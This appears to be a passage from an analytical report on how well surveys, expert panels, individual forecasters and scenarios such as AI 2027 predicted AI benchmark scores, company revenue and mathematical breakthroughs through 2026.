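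- Some may have answered about adoption, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible.

If the third or fourth explanation is right, respondents were answering different questions, and both dates could be reasonable. Neither date is very reliable if the second is right, because the answers would then depend on what people had just been thinking about.

The forecasts also depended on whether the question fixed the year or the probability. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the 2047 date falls between their forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057. Forecasts moved earlier after 2022 whichever group is used, because even 34 years is shorter than the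 previous round's combined forecast of 37 years.

### Criticisms and replies

Most people who receive the survey don't answer it. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results, one reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the invitation, and would have answered differently.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size, and that another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of very capable machines gave a median 5% probability of human extinction, the same as the whole group.

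These replies deal mostly with the survey's findings on extinction, and much less of the evidence concerns dates. One check found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. This bias can't account for much of the error on language tasks, though, because the response rates weren't far apart.

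Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, criticises how AI Impacts turns survey answers into a date. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such distortions make little difference to the average.

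The choice of headline date matters much more. Adamczewski found that people cite the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, and proposed a single estimate based on both questions. It gives a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the commonly cited 2047. Combining the questions this way treats them as equally good measures of the same event, which is reasonable if the answers differ only because of framing, but not if respondents took the questions to mean different things.

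Adamczewski would rather not report a single year, because it hides how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could take over all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds.

Grace and colleagues accept that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. They argue that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses are at least informed. But neither a respondent's years in AI nor their citation count significantly affected the date they gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

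## Have forecasters done better since 2025?

People who made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 could see how far off earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU had been. The first large group of them did much better on benchmarks. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close, and one was too high. But the same group expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did, and several forecasts for 2026 proved too low within months. The best-known exception to this underestimation is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that has so far been somewhat faster than actual progress.

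### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, collected forecasts between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that people were then arguing about whether AI progress was stalling.

The 421 respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the collective forecast of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 was 2047. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This group was therefore more likely than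 most to expect too much of AI in 2025.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday work on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

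| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasters' intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. This was much better than in the 2021 contest, though only about 130 to 150 people gave an interval for each benchmark, and they were all forecasting the same five outcomes.

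The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. On December 20, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and people who answered after it were about 10 points too high.

On Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, respondents seem to have made two mistakes. Many thought about how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. The organisers also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

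Respondents who overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified often argued that companies work hard to raise their scores on it, and that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and can't fully explain why the best score stopped near 81%, even though at least one model had solved each of 87% of the problems.

Some of these comparisons are approximate. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems.

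Respondents' long-run views about AI did not predict how accurate their short-run forecasts were. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also found no connection between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

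### Revenue and public concern

The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

Part of the error came from another out-of-date starting point. The organisers gave the previous total as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have given a forecast that was far too low.

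Revenue measures adoption more than capability, so the error in forecasting it was not a failure to foresee what AI could do. It counts against the common view that enthusiasts predict benchmarks well but overestimate how much people will use the technology. The forecasts of public concern fit that view better. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Respondents had mixed success in forecasting the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models.

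### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's readers volunteered for a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, wanted to choose its own participants and question them every month, so it created a panel known as LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It began work in June 2025 and will continue until 2028.

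*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company employees for believing in it. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress than they did on 71% of the forecasts.

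One of the panel's first clear misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

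A reader replied that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the median forecast was equivalent to about two. Several earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or more. But because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, reaching a score five years early doesn't mean the model's ability was five years ahead of the forecast.

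The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon is a better test. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed. That passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

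The panel's experts and superforecasters gave answers close to the older trend, in effect forecasting a return to slower growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the 50% reliability horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rates, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by December at the slower rate and 5.6 hours at the faster one. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 6 hours and still considered that on track in October 2026.

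In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected much less of AI than domain experts did. On this panel the gap has nearly closed, and on time horizons it has reversed. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. Since the panel began, superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts have.

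### A disputed question about 2030

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Experts gave 23% for "rapid" progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. This became the panel's most quoted early finding, but it was quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a probability the institute had not asked for.

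titotal, a blogger who took up a criticism first made by Yarrow Bouchard, showed why the two questions have different answers. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist's best estimate of the share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Somebody else could give the same answer while holding quite different beliefs about AI and about the panel. The question also came with more than three pages of description, so many people may have misread it. At least one superforecaster admitted to doing so.

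The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be scored. It said a question about AI progress itself could not be, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that none of the project's main findings depended on this question, which was one of 18. titotal accepted the need for scoring but thought the institute should also have asked directly for the probability.

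Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, although forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario describes had no lower option to choose. The correction does not address this problem. The 23% figure is therefore poor evidence that experts expect either too little or too much progress.

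### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, a researcher who specialises in AI forecasting, came third in AI Digest's survey, although her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. Like most respondents, she greatly underestimated revenue. On January 14, 2026, she published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion.

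Cotra extended the long-run trend to get a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours, then raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. Cotra now guessed more than 100 hours.

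The evidence for that revision was thin. METR had so few long tasks that its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the fact that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. That result suggests her original forecast was low, but METR's tasks in March were not hard enough to distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

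Other close observers of time horizons have erred in both directions. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but progress turned out to be only moderately faster than before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported that the horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the expected four times or so.

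Cotra also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, she reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on August 13 | Harder task (20%) | Status on August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
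| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Nearly done | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
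| Mathematics | Solve the year's hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed about three of the easier tasks and, if the mathematics paper counts, one of the harder ones. Her probabilities therefore looked accurate so far, although AI could still complete more tasks before the end of the year. Cotra herself concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

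These verdicts involve a lot of judgment, and two AI models, Fable and Sol, helped Cotra reach them. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. In January, people whose opinions she respects told her the forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. He estimated that what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to 18 months.

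Some of his clearest evidence comes from revenue. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even without xAI, that total is close to Cotra's median for the end of the year. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of tasks at work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. But they were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output.

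Todd also scored his own forecasts. Of his five LEAP forecasts, three were still inside his intervals, while those for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too slow. His median revenue forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too high. He traces his low forecasts mainly to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often settled on a rate halfway between the old and the new.

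Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his finding that most forecasts were low. He selected the questions after many of the answers were known. The forecasters had given numbers and dates, while the executives had mostly made loose remarks, which are easier to treat as nearly right. In *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (January 2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy listed predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and judged that none had come true. Todd allows an extra year for predictions to come true, which would excuse such misses but not a superforecaster whose predicted date was a year too late.

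### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* attaches dates to enough of its numbers that its authors can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's.

By the time *AI 2027* came out, all its authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them explained that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for an explosion in AI abilities, but that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other authors had later dates still. The article suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

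They did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, ten months of progress in the scenario takes a little over fifteen months in reality. The results varied widely:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, and the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.
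- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the authors' model implied, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how such results are combined. It comes from averaging within categories first. A simple average over all the predictions gives 75%, and the median gives 84%.

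The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data centres accounted for most of the 65%. Progress on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which does reflect real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the leading company. The scenario's authors attribute much of the low uplift figure to overestimating how much AI was helping at the start.

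Later grades were higher. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 that the pace was more like 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of that rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified.

The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. Its chapter on mid-2026 has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, and a leading American company protecting itself against major criminal groups. The authors found no sign of the first and doubted the second. They call their forecast of rising public concern about AI their biggest error, because the poll they chose showed no increase, although they suspect the poll was a poor measure.

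### The forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions. By the end of 2025, he expected programming to be automated in late 2029, later than the scenario implied. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to their forecast for when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. It is too early to score any of these forecasts.

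The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR studied the company for eleven weeks and estimated that its models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. In their most aggressive model, published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

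If the estimate is right, even people known for expecting fast progress had badly underestimated it. But the estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. The 95% interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be less than a tenth. METR called the 80% a guess, and it removed from the public version the evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

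Other forecasters revised their views at about the same time. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz described similar changes by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, though many sceptics did not change their minds. Much of this revision was a response to the same METR report, so the agreement among these forecasters adds little to METR's evidence.

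## Why did mathematics surprise nearly everyone?

In December 2024, AI researchers thought that AI would not solve one of the famous open problems in mathematics until about 2054. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. It was the first Millennium Prize problem solved by AI, and it came only fourteen months after AI's first gold-level result at a school Olympiad. Forecasters had already underestimated how quickly AI would improve at school competitions and the FrontierMath benchmark, but they underestimated its progress in research by much more. Many of them assumed that AI could become very good at problems with known answers and still be decades away from finding new proofs.

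### The Olympiad

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Three years earlier, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

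In November 2021, two prominent writers on AI risk estimated the chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, expected AI progress to be fairly smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, expected it to be more sudden. They chose Olympiad gold because they wanted a near-term event on which they disagreed. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

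Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky won, but a forecast of 50% would have beaten both. The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, because he thought it twice as likely. If AI had failed, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. The wager is also weak evidence about their real disagreement, since a smooth trend steeper than Christiano expected would have produced the same medal.

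Christiano gave AI a lower chance, 4%, of solving the contest's hardest problem. His doubt held up in 2025, when Gemini Deep Think solved five problems but missed the sixth, usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got full marks.

### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems need ingenuity but only school mathematics. FrontierMath's problems need specialist knowledge as well, although their authors know the answers.

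Todd forecast on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, a year before Todd expected 32%, and it reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years before he expected 97%.

These forecasts look stranger beside AI Digest's survey, taken more than six months earlier, in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Todd and most of the panel had more evidence, but their forecasts for 2026 were lower than the earlier group's for 2025.

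The jump from 40% to 94% also looks more abrupt than it was. The odds of solving a problem show the pace of progress better than percentages do near the top and bottom of a scale. When AI Digest's survey opened at the end of November 2024, the best score was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. By the end of 2025 the odds were 2 to 3, a 33-fold rise in thirteen months. By September 2026 they were nearly 16 to 1, a further 24-fold rise in about nine months. If the odds had kept growing at the earlier rate, the score in September would have been about 88%.

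So a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have foreseen most of the jump without predicting any acceleration. This calculation assumes that odds grow steadily, and it uses very few data points. But Todd says a closely related mistake was one reason his forecasts were low. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

### Famous open problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven unsolved problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. By the end of August 2026, mathematicians had solved one. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when AI would be able to solve a problem of that caliber. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024, and Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel a looser version. Metaculus had a separate forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude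 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the history of that forecast.

| Event | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a long-standing open problem without human help | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 | September 2026 |
| The same | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI routinely proves theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Even chance by about 2045 | Unclear |
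| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Expert panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
| The same | Metaculus, November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 |

Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to solve a famous problem moved about four years later, while AI was close to saturating the MATH benchmark. The figures may not be exactly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that respondents treated progress on benchmarks as progress towards doing research.

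An early sign came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that stretches and spins ever faster as its core shrinks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranks this as by far the most important proof AI had found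 by then.

The people who ran the system were surprised too. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). The agents had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Outsiders had never seen the model, so secrecy explains part of the public's surprise, but not Brown's.

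On October 6, OpenAI announced solutions to many more open problems. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. OpenAI's agents had tried the same problem eleven weeks earlier and failed, so the failure of the best available system was a poor guide to what AI could do later that year.

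Metaculus forecasters had brought their date forward by several years between July and November, but when the proof appeared in 2026, their forecast was still about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. AI forecasters did no better. Shortly before the announcement, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

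### How wrong were the forecasts?

A forecaster whose median date is decades away can still give an early result some chance. If the panel's 60% by 2040 is spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 6% a year. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, a secondary source, gives the panel's forecast for 2030 as 20%, or between 4% and 5% a year. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. Forecasters with these views gave the actual outcome roughly one chance in twenty. One miss that bad could be bad luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when the same people were also too low on the Olympiad or FrontierMath.

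The exact wording of the 2023 survey also matters, because AI had to solve one problem from a list of famous ones "without more input from humans". OpenAI's experiment fits this description closely, since the company gave its agents the six remaining problems and they solved one. But people had influenced the attempt. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems with the help of AI for nearly a year, and OpenAI started after hearing the rumours. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

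The Riemann proof doesn't meet the survey's standard, because Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him. It easily meets the panel's standard of substantial help. The forecast for publishable theorems is still unresolved, because respondents had to imagine AI choosing its own theorems as well as proving them, and the celebrated results of 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had already asked.

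Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this progress in July 2025, and Todd credits him as one of the few who did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one success is weak evidence that he forecasts well, since technology executives make many bold predictions. An overestimate could also be closer to the truth than a cautious forecast. The forecaster who gave a 60% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem during 2025 was only about eight months too early.

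### Known answers and new proofs

The 2023 survey is good evidence of what AI researchers assumed. It asked separately about the Putnam, a competition for university students, which it described as having known but very difficult answers. Respondents expected AI to match the best human entrants within ten years, prove publishable theorems in 22 years, and solve a famous open problem in 27. They had the order right, but they expected at least twelve years between success at the Putnam and publishable theorems.

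When Todd gave his 7%, he likewise thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having real new insight.

In 2024 there were good reasons to doubt that AI models' success in mathematics competitions would carry over to research. Unlike a student in a competition, a researcher working on an open problem doesn't know whether it has a solution, whether it can be solved in a few hours, or whether standard techniques are enough. AI models had also been trained on many worked solutions to competition problems, so their high scores may partly have reflected familiarity.

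This argument leaves out how much research consists of finding the right use for something already known. Proofs and Prompts also quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's system used this trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, even though they relied on a known trick.

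The Riemann proof followed a similar pattern. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. One proof of that version uses an argument by Sergei Stepanov, and Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of that argument. A central step of Stepanov's argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude found a substitute by chaining together constructions from another part of number theory. Claude suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. The work took about six weeks, starting from one of OpenAI's October results.

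The gap was real. AI won gold at the Olympiad before it could solve famous open problems, and OpenAI's September attempt cost millions of dollars in computing. But better models and much more effort per problem were enough to close the gap, while the forecasters had treated it as a difference in kind that would take a new idea to overcome.

### What automatic checking changes

Both Millennium Prize proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) contrasts this with the much weaker test of asking another language model whether a proof looks convincing. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people meant to prove, so experts still have to read the statement, though not the rest of the code.

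AI models make mistakes, and many people expected this to keep them out of research. An assistant that is right one time in a thousand is useless in most work, but it can be extremely valuable in mathematics if something reliable picks out the right answer. OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents at once and needed only one correct proof. AI's typical answer was therefore a poor basis for forecasting what it could do in mathematics.

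Computer checking also shortened the time between a discovery and its acceptance. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). No team of referees could have read it in a reasonable time, but independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. For comparison, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the same problem that he says is far from ready.

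Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution before a different model spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean. The agents must have been able to tell promising arguments from bad ones fairly well without a complete formal check. That ability might carry over to fields that have no equivalent of Lean.

### Beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including the work of improving AI. Redwood Research found that AI could complete far longer programming tasks when the results were easy to check, which supports the general claim. The claim about improving AI has weaker support, because researchers have to run a new training method to learn whether it works. Some of those experiments take weeks and cost millions of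 dollars, while checking a step in a proof costs almost nothing.

AI has improved more slowly at tasks without a clear test of success. Cotra's milestones for video and for organising events were only roughly on schedule in August, and robots mastered laundry later than forecast. Anyone who raised all their AI forecasts by the size of the error in mathematics would have badly overestimated progress on these tasks.

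The wrong forecasts about mathematics are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The systems that saturated FrontierMath and solved open problems came from the same few companies within months of each other, and probably succeeded because of the same improvements. However, since November's result on the Riemann hypothesis, it is harder to argue that the famous problems AI solved happened to suit it, because people had been naming that hypothesis as a test for decades.

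Forecasters may already have overcorrected. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the chance of an answer before 2028 implied by a prediction market rose from 5% to more than 50%. The implied chance of a verified answer within 37 days was 16%. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low, but that the jump was an overreaction and 16% was too high.

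## Which well-known public predictions failed, and in which direction?

Famous predictions about AI have failed in both directions since the 1950s. Sceptics have mostly been wrong about single tasks, such as playing Go or passing an economics exam, which AI managed years or decades before they expected. Enthusiasts' mistakes have mostly been predictions that AI would take over whole jobs by a date when, as it turned out, people were still doing them. Several well-known cases don't fit this pattern, and lists of famous predictions can't show how often people were wrong.

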